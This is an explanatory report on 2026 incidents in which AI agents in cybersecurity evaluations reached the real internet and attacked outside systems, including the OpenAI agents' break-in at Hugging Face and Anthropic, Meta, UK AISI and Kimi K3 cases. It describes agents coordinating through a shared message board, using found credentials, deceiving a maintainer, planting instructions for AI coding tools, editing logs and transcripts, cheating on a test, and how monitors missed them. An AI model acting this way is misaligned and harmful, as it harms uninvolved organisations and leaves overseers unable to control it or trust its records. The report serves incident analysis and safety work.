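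Two other monitors gave more varied results. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action the agent proposes, and the agent can try something else if the classifier refuses. The offline monitor is part of the system for reviewing internal use.

| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: actions it would have blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor, with the written reasoning | about 1% of actions flagged | flagged, because the model wrote about the harm | about 50% of actions flagged |
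| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | about 50% of actions flagged | not flagged | not given |

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents. In a few trials that resumed each run after a block, Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. The research model's attack looked so much like a normal exercise that auto mode, which is instructed to permit such exercises, let most of it through.

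The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. Its 1% flag rate was also about the same as an earlier version's rate on ordinary internal traffic, so the few flags would not have stood out. Reading more of the run would not have helped much, because the same mistaken premise appeared throughout.

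Removing the reasoning raised the flag rate for Mythos 5 to about 50%, but it made the monitor miss the research model's attack, where the harm was hard to recognise without the model's own remarks about it. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating whatever either version flagged, would have caught all three incidents, provided the version with the reasoning was kept for Opus 4.7. It would also have produced more false alarms. Anthropic says it will make its offline monitoring more robust to biased reasoning, and has meanwhile added another classifier for incidents like these.

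In these cases, monitoring missed a model that was not trying to hide, and deliberate evasion is harder to catch. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's offline monitoring, and the monitor caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy. Anthropic thought its model at the time was unlikely to find that strategy without help, but acknowledges that its monitoring depends significantly on keeping the weaknesses secret.

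### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI describes alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. Its agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI already had software that read the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but it had focused much less on research workloads such as this evaluation. It is now extending that monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

OpenAI estimates that its present system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident at length and improving its ability to find this sort of behaviour. The estimate would mean more alongside the number of alerts that the same settings produce in an ordinary week, because a page isn't useful if it arrives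 among hundreds of false ones. Somebody also has to act on the page, and after the June alert, on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

### Records that the agent cannot change

Offline review is reliable only if the logs are accurate. Anthropic logs all its reinforcement learning runs and most evaluations, which allows later investigation "absent tampering". An agent with no interest in deceiving people may still have a reason to tamper if it expects an automated grader to read the transcript. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs or logs to hide cheating. It says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use.

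Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, conducted an outside investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had altered some of the transcripts. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement and is a good reason not to treat a transcript alone as sufficient evidence.

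The program that logs an agent's actions needs to run outside the sandbox, and the agent must have no credentials that let it edit or delete entries. Sending each entry out of the sandbox immediately also protects the record of the early part of a run if the agent later takes over its machine. The log can still contain false information because it stores whatever the sandbox sends, but investigators can compare it with separate network, host and account records.

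A genuine record may also be incomplete or too large to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts, and their data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Sometimes an AI system's activity is not recorded at all. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started others that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

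In another case, a common-cause failure, one setting disabled both blocking and monitoring. From May 2025 to April 2026, it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests for outside contractors who rate Claude's answers. It also switched off the log of what those classifiers would have flagged, so no flags reached the reviewers. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had kept transcripts separately, and when it searched them afterwards, it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

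## How did OpenAI's agents get out of a sealed environment in 2026?

The agents got out through the package service, which was connected to the internet although their sandboxes were not. Agents first used it to get online on May 26, 2026, and they broke into Hugging Face on July 11. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble before the break-in, in late May, on June 27 and on July 5.

Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's side comes from the company itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains no reasoning from employees, and OpenAI does describe several decisions without explaining why people made them. The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not examine OpenAI's response. All times below are in UTC.

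### May: notes and a first way out

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about inadequate security months before the agents' attacks, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times. The executives told the employees that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time.

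OpenAI's main safeguards at that point were separate containers and network controls, but many runs logged in to the same package service with the same credential.

On May 8, during a training run, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent with no internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent tried to get online through the package service and failed, but it left a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the service asking for it. From May 13, other agents found the notes and began adding their own.

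The agents passed notes between runs using their ordinary login, which let them store files on the service. Giving each run its own copy of the service would have prevented this. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the software was not explicitly designed to keep different users' activity apart.

On May 26, agents escaped to the internet by exploiting a flaw in the package service, relying partly on information from the notes. The same day, agents in an unrelated project, which had restricted web access through a cache, found six publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to write to the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July break-in, but it was an early sign that agents would use other people's credentials on an outside company's systems.

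Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the notes and saw agents going online without permission. These were the two problems that made the July attack possible. OpenAI does not name the team or describe what it did next.

A response at that point could have made a large difference, because OpenAI had not yet trained the model that did most of the damage. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the dates from a talk that OpenAI gave at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" research model on June 11. The model had access to the package service and could use messages that earlier models had left there. If OpenAI had deleted the messages and closed the route to the internet in late May, the new model would have had to find its own way out without help from earlier models.

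### June 27: an alert and a decision to continue

On the evening of June 26, agents took administrator control of the package service during ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Within about 20 minutes, they had created two administrator accounts.

The staff who responded to the network alert the next day found that ExploitGym agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Hacking evaluations are likely to set off security alarms even when they work as planned, which may have made this alert easier to dismiss.

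The monitoring had worked, and the people on call had enough information to justify a pause. If they had stopped the run and inspected the service, they would probably have found the new administrator accounts. Instead, the agents kept control for another eight days, and by June 29 they were running their own programs on the service.

It is less clear that stopping the run would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. After OpenAI cleaned up the package service in July, agents found another way out in less than two days. An earlier repair of the same kind might only have made the next escape happen sooner. To stop the events that led to the attack, someone would have had to recognise on June 27 that agents were cooperating across sandboxes and treat that as a containment failure.

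### July 5: a repair that missed part of the problem

OpenAI discovered the full compromise after the agents overloaded the package service, which failed late on July 4. During the recovery, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 on July 5. They found an unauthorised account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 on July 6, they had a rebuilt version online.

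OpenAI quickly dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and reported it to the software's developer. It also removed the shared credential from new work and restricted the requests that agents could make. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed.

However, the rebuilt service could still reach the internet, and agents in different sandboxes still shared it. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although the team in late May and the responders in June had both seen agents using it. The rebuild erased the notes as a side effect, but the new research model kept whatever it had learned while training in an environment that had the message board and the internet route.

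OpenAI's decision to resume its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7 is the point in the published record where it most clearly could have prevented the break-in. The company already knew that agents under test had taken over a server outside their sandboxes. It could have kept the evaluations paused until the package service had no route to the internet, or until the monitors that read agents' reasoning covered these runs.

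### July 8 to 13: the break-in

The agents needed about a day at most. At 00:06 on July 8, they reached a public website through the rebuilt package service, and that afternoon they found a new way to leave messages there.

On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. The second then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent got online anyway by exploiting the package service.

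The new message board grew quickly, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, using several models. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures exclude messages agents exchanged elsewhere.

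OpenAI launched more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of the new agents found the board and joined the attack. The launches were routine, and no one at OpenAI knew they were adding to the attack. By the afternoon of July 11, most agents active on the board were working on it.

The board let hundreds of agents use a credential or a flaw that one of them had found. Some agents organised the work of the rest. In a random sample of 30 agents, the investigators found nine that had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator.

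The agents reached Hugging Face through other organisations' systems. On July 9, they took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had made publicly accessible, and used it as a base outside the sealed environment. They did not compromise Modal's own platform. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials, all with write access, in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Revoking the credentials when they first became public would have prevented at least this access.

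Early on July 11, agents obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live services. At 16:07 they ran their first command on one of those machines. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of a single machine to having administrator access across several clusters, or groups of machines managed together. According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 production servers. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories.

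OpenAI gives no sign that anyone there knew about the attack while it was happening. Its timeline lists no alert between July 5 and July 19. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Activity on the message board fell sharply towards the end of July 13.

### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, reports that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. The agents had come in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, then spread through several clusters over the weekend. A language model that sorts security signals helped connect the separate signs of an attack. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend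 may have slowed its response.

Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials it knew the intruders had reached, and reported the attack to law enforcement. To work out what had happened, its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff then used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on their own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

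The attacking agents ran without OpenAI's production classifiers, which limit what a model may help with, while similar safeguards hindered the people investigating the agents. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, though it does not argue against such safeguards.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later and fuller reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. While trying to stop the agents, Hugging Face reached the outside base they had used and recovered many of the details from its logs. The agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to cybersecurity tests, but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

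Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that the absence of an unauthorised package release does not show that the agents were unable to change a package. OpenAI's account supports this. On July 13, its agents modified a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change, although the change never reached a released product.

The accounts also differ on the agents' goal. Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the answers to the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

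### July 16 to 21: two investigations, one incident

Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it published its disclosure. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

By then, agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The alert about unusual account activity came at 12:03 on July 19, and the agents gained much more access over the next few hours. By 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the system meant to detect it.

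By 15:59 agents had also gained full control of a machine underneath the package service. In a separate run that day, agents using another internal model found a key that earlier agents had left in the service from a compromise six days before, and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI linked its incident to the break-in at Hugging Face on July 20. While investigating the July 19 alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted the company about replacing them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It told OpenAI that the name of OpenAI's package server had come up in its investigation. If Hugging Face had found that name by July 17 and the two companies had compared evidence, they might have found the link before the agents reached OpenAI's stored secrets.

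OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21. Its first account focused on the July evaluation and described one of the two models as "pre-release". A week later, the company clarified that this model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release. It also reported that, during the Hugging Face incident, its agents had accessed one account on each of four other services. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two.

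OpenAI took longer to disclose the earlier warnings. It described the notes from May at Black Hat on August 5. Willison's timeline of that talk includes neither the internal sighting in late May nor the decision on June 27 to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI published both on August 26, five weeks after its first disclosure. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI was more candid in its summary, released the same day, which says that they "should have". Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI that week as part of an investigation into the incident.

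### How long the shutdown took

OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs more than five hours after the July 19 alert. Shutting down the model behind most of the attack took several days.

| Step | When | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Responders begin stopping active ExploitGym runs | July 19, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Responders delete an administrator account that an agent had created that day | July 20, 00:55 | 12 hours 52 minutes |
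| OpenAI blocks all new ExploitGym runs | by July 20 | about a day |
| Staff report that all work using the family of research models has stopped | by July 23 | about 4 days |
| OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it | July 25 | about 6 days |
| OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family | by July 29 | about 10 days |

In the first hours of July 20, responders also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then temporarily denied its research sandboxes all outbound network access, and eventually removed the package service from that environment. It locked down the main model's weights and did not automatically allow even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations to restart. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning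 run was still on hold.

The later entries in the table show how hard it was to be sure that everything had stopped. Staff reported the model family shut down by July 23, but OpenAI dates the end of all training and use of the main model to July 25, and another version turned up after that. A large developer may have many saved versions of a model running in different projects, and it can miss some when it orders a shutdown if its list of where they are running is incomplete.

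The first five and a half hours were the most damaging. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. On July 19, a pause on that schedule would have come at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents had read the stored secrets. But the alert that day concerned unusual account activity, and responders did not connect it to ExploitGym until later, so they would not yet have known which evaluation to pause. OpenAI is now building tools to find and stop evaluations across the company by task, type of work or type of agent.

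## What went wrong in Anthropic's evaluations and at the UK AI Security Institute?

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its own models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. On July 28, UK AISI discovered that agents it was testing had targeted real people and organisations. In both cases, the agents could get online without breaking through a boundary. Anthropic's tests had an internet connection that the company didn't know about, and UK AISI had provided one on purpose.

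### A connection nobody had checked

The evaluation firm Irregular built the environments for all of Anthropic's incidents. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises against fictional targets. Anthropic explained in its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. It had set no limit on where they could search, which would have mattered little in a sealed environment.

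Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" with its partner. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also calls the access unintentional, but argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. Irregular plans to agree each exercise's set-up and assumptions with customers more clearly. The two companies may have had different ideas about which exercises were supposed to be offline, and neither explains who was responsible for checking.

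Because Anthropic mistakenly thought the environment was sealed, it was willing to run the models without the classifiers and misuse monitoring that it uses for released models. It also told the models the same thing, which gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Anthropic says that carefully checking every path to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Claude Opus 4.7's container was connected directly, but Claude Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, and an unreleased research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack. A quick check from the agent's own machine could have found the direct connection and missed the other two routes.

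### Four break-ins

Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage Anthropic found in July. Its task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. It downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted a user's account, and it stopped only when the company's server no longer responded.

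The same thing happened in three other runs of the exercise. Across the four runs, the agents took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but never stopped because of it.

Mythos 5 was online after about 30 actions. It then tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. This took more than 1,300 actions, mostly to open an account, and at one point the model looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI's automatic security checks removed it, less than an hour after it appeared.

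Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One of these environments leaked credentials, and the agent used them to get into the security company's live database. The company's sandbox had protected its machines from the package but had apparently held credentials that worked outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 didn't stop either, and its session timed out while it was preparing another package.

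The research model started on its assigned target, but the environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours while the run continued. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other machines looking for the missing one. It broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and installed a remote-control program. Then it recognised the company's name, concluded that the company was not part of the exercise, and ended the attack. This was the only one of the four incidents in which an agent stopped because its target was real.

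The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its target unreachable by creating a conflict between two network addresses. It recognised that it could no longer finish the task and used the command for giving up, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its test software. The agent tried to give up seven more times.

It also kept looking for the target, and it found the route to the internet that the research model would later use. It gained administrator access to an outside party's machine, collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the agent used up its token allowance. The open path in this case came from Irregular's environment, but the broken stop command was Anthropic's mistake.

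The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The research model used the same route as in the January incident, and the date in its reasoning is June 2026, so the route probably stayed open for about five months.

None of the three organisations raised the alarm. Anthropic tried to contact them on July 27 but could reach only two, and neither had detected the break-in. PyPI had removed the malicious package long before, but the removal didn't reveal that an AI company's test had produced it.

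### How the first search missed the January run

Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet, though Claude was not necessarily online in all of them.

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had a huge number of records, so it used AI agents to search them. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while assembling material for METR's outside investigation, and a scan of them revealed the January incident. The transcript of that incident had not been among those reviewed in July.

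This resembles the mistake behind the incidents, since in both cases Anthropic did not fully know which environments were connected to the internet. Its later scan of 481 million transcripts relied less on that knowledge, because it looked for signs of internet access in the transcripts themselves.

The first search found six harmful runs among the 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Routine spot checks are therefore unlikely to catch such incidents. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a reviewer who read only the beginning of a transcript would often have seen an ordinary exercise.

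### UK AISI's open connection

UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and the agents could use the internet to download tools.

OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, reports that the instructions identified the networks to attack and named several systems as off limits. UK AISI did not tell the agents what they could and could not do on the internet. It therefore expected them not to attack outsiders but had no technical control to stop them. UK AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except those in which agents were told to attack something.

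Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs, although these are small numbers for comparing models.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one long effort. It searched the internet for words connected with its exercise and found a public software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It apparently thought the project was part of the exercise. The agent proposed a malicious change to the code and tried to deceive the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also contacted people directly and planted instructions intended for their AI coding tools.

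The maintainer refused the change. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), a suspicious outsider ran the code in a sandbox, and the agent then briefly had access to that sandbox. The outsider warned publicly that the code was malware. The agent denied this and edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. If the maintainer had been less careful, the project's users might have installed the malicious code.

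Agents in different runs also helped one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate on the exercise, along with accounts and other material, which later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. Agents at OpenAI had needed a shared package service to exchange notes, but these agents could use any public website, so giving each run its own machine did not isolate the runs.

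GPT-5.6 Sol also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server contained attack code meant for the simulated network. The arrangement did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

The institute responded much faster than OpenAI had. On the morning of July 28, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. OpenAI had taken more than five hours to begin stopping its runs after the alert on July 19.

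Detection was slower, coming three days into the evaluation, and it involved some luck. The agent had used the anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, and that unusual traffic set off the alarm. UK AISI had allowed ordinary visits to GitHub, so those might not have attracted attention.

UK AISI attributes the incident partly to the exercise itself. The institute had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the task seemed impossible without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed.

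Willison was surprised that UK AISI had not restricted the network at all, and thought the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were also off. His criticism of the network is fair, because UK AISI says it granted access so that agents could download tools, which it could have allowed with a list of permitted sites or a local store of packages. It also wanted to match the conditions of a capable human attacker, and a restricted connection would have done that less well. That was a reason to accept some risk to its own systems, but not to put the people who maintain software on GitHub at risk, since they had not agreed to take part.

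### One supplier, three developers

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from one of its environments and attacked a real website. The models had found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI had also falsely told the models that they were offline.

Meta's case became public the following week. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in to Fortune (2026), and its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). According to Cyber Daily, Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.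 Since the developer and the supplier agree, there is little doubt that Meta's incident had the same cause as Anthropic's.

Irregular focuses on one exercise, in which a model plays a malicious employee trying to access a company's data. Its engineers had invented a company name and checked that nobody was using it, but missed a little-known website with that name. Models from several customers later attacked the site, which lacked common protections. This account fits both Opus 4.7's incident and the one OpenAI describes. During its attack, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Models from different developers may have repeatedly broken into a small organisation's site without anyone telling the organisation.

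Irregular traces the issue to a single exercise and says that all later disclosures concern the same underlying problem. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three July incidents and the January incident each involved a different exercise. The coincidence of names explains only Opus 4.7's choice of victim, since the other models attacked a security company, a stranger's cloud systems and an unrelated machine. Anthropic's account is more convincing because it describes each run in detail, and it implies that the faulty internet access affected more than one exercise.

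Three competing developers used the same supplier, Irregular, so a mistake in its environments affected all of them. Hiring a specialist does not add an independent layer of containment if the customer relies on the specialist's word that the environment is sealed. Irregular also typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least several thousand simulations, which leaves little time to verify every connection.

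One advantage of sharing a supplier was that OpenAI learned of the problem five days after Anthropic found it. If each developer had built its own faulty environment, each would have had to find the fault itself.

Blaming Irregular also leaves out the developers' own decisions. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta in an August 7 letter about its containment, its ability to detect unusual activity and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Those questions apply equally to Anthropic and OpenAI, since a customer can refuse to lower its safeguards until it has checked the supplier's environment. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes as though the responsibility were its own.

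### Kimi K3 and the UK institute's software

News coverage often grouped these incidents with one involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The American firm Frontier Security disclosed that case, not Moonshot, which did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*.

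The Next Web (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the sandbox's outbound connection open. During a test of defensive skills, Kimi K3 went online and downloaded the answers from GitHub. The headline overstates this, because the model didn't defeat any boundary or break into anyone's systems. Its cheating matters mainly because it makes the score worthless.

Frontier had built its sandbox with UK AISI's free testing software. Frontier said it had not intentionally enabled internet access, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. UK AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users have to configure the software themselves. If many users misunderstood the same setting, widely used software could become a common cause of failure, much as Irregular did. One disputed case is not enough to show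 that this has happened, and nothing in the coverage connects the case to Irregular.

Google has since said that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside systems, according to a September NBC News report cited in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

### The cases compared

The table includes OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the only case here in which agents escaped.

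| Case | Boundary intended | Boundary in fact | Safeguards switched off | Who detected it, and after how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | No direct internet access | Agents defeated it through a connected package service | Production classifiers | Hugging Face, within five days; OpenAI recognised its own role after nine |
| Anthropic, three incidents disclosed in July | No internet access | Open path, left by mistake | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts; about three months for the earliest |
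| Anthropic, January incident | No internet access | Open path, left by mistake | Cyber safeguards used on released models | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR; about seven months |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | No internet access | Open path, left by mistake | Some safeguards reduced | Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29; delay unknown |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at Irregular | No internet access | Open path, left by mistake | Unclear | Unclear |
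| UK AISI | Internet for tools, attacks only on the simulated network | Open path, provided on purpose; no technical limit on attacking outsiders | Developers' cyber classifiers | UK AISI's general security monitoring; three days after the evaluation began |
| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | No internet access | Open path, left by mistake | Unclear | Frontier Security; delay unknown |

The long delays in Anthropic's cases are surprising because a sealed environment should be the easiest kind to monitor. Irregular compares finding these incidents to looking for a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack", since agents in such tests launch attacks constantly and most monitoring tools flag the legitimate ones too. This makes it hard to judge from a transcript whether an attack is part of the exercise.

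If an environment is designed to have no internet access, any successful connection to a public address shows that something is wrong, whatever the agent does with it. An alarm for such connections would produce few false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed their network logs more thoroughly. UK AISI could not have used such a simple alarm because its agents were allowed online, so it would have had to distinguish acceptable visits from harmful ones.

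## Was the fault in the environments or in the models?

Each of the break-ins in 2026 required two failures. Agents could reach systems that nobody meant them to reach, and they attacked those systems once they got there. Commentators disagree about which failure matters more. If a model reliably stops when it finds itself out of bounds, a gap in the sandbox is a near miss, but otherwise the sandbox has to prevent the harm alone.

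### The case against the environments

On July 30, Anthropic called its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent. Anthropic argued that its false statement about internet access had misled the models. It also argued that a realistic target was not a clear warning, because hacking exercises often contain realistic details. It said its usual safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

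Security specialists mostly blamed the environments. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos the day after Anthropic's disclosure, describes a containment problem with familiar remedies. Claude had got in through weak passwords and reused credentials, and the controls that stop a human intruder from using those also stop an agent. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security firm Acalvio, as arguing that if safety testing depends entirely on the test environment, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model". Another executive, Aviv Nahum, blamed "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion".

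It is hard to dispute that the environments were at fault. Even after becoming much more critical of its models, Anthropic still believed that its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. The argument fits OpenAI's case less well, because its agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service. But OpenAI had chosen to connect the sandboxes to a service with internet access, which was an ordinary design decision.

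The same reasoning also supports faulting the models, since there would have been no harm if they had stopped. The security commentary from that summer also relied on Anthropic's first account of what its models had believed, which Anthropic later revised.

### The case against the models

OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to use only one specified flaw in the target software, and were warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. When the attack began, 533 agents had already spent at least four hours on the message board. Over 90% of them took part, some perhaps only briefly.

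Claude Opus 4.7 usually recognised that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic paused the transcript at various points in the attack and questioned the model, which 89% of the time answered that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When the researchers then asked who had granted that authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. It could evidently work this out, but it had not checked during the attack.

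Early on, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then decided that the internet was simulated. One of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It still believed this while looking for money to pay for a phone number, which a hacking exercise would be unlikely to involve.

The UK AISI incident is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July explanation. Internet access there was deliberate, so a false statement about being offline probably can't explain what Mythos 5 did.

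### Replaying the transcripts with different evidence

Anthropic changed its view in two steps. On August 31, Anthropic wrote that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, and the other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September it published experiments that tested whether a mistaken belief had really caused the behaviour. The main method was resampling, which works as follows:

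1. Researchers choose a point in the transcript shortly before a harmful action, such as the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package.
2. They edit what the model has just seen. For example, they add a security certificate that makes a website look more clearly real, or more clearly fake.
3. They run the model from that point many times. If they want to follow it for several turns, another Claude model invents the results of its commands.
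4. A grading model counts how often it still takes the harmful action, and the researchers compare that rate with the rate for the unedited transcript.

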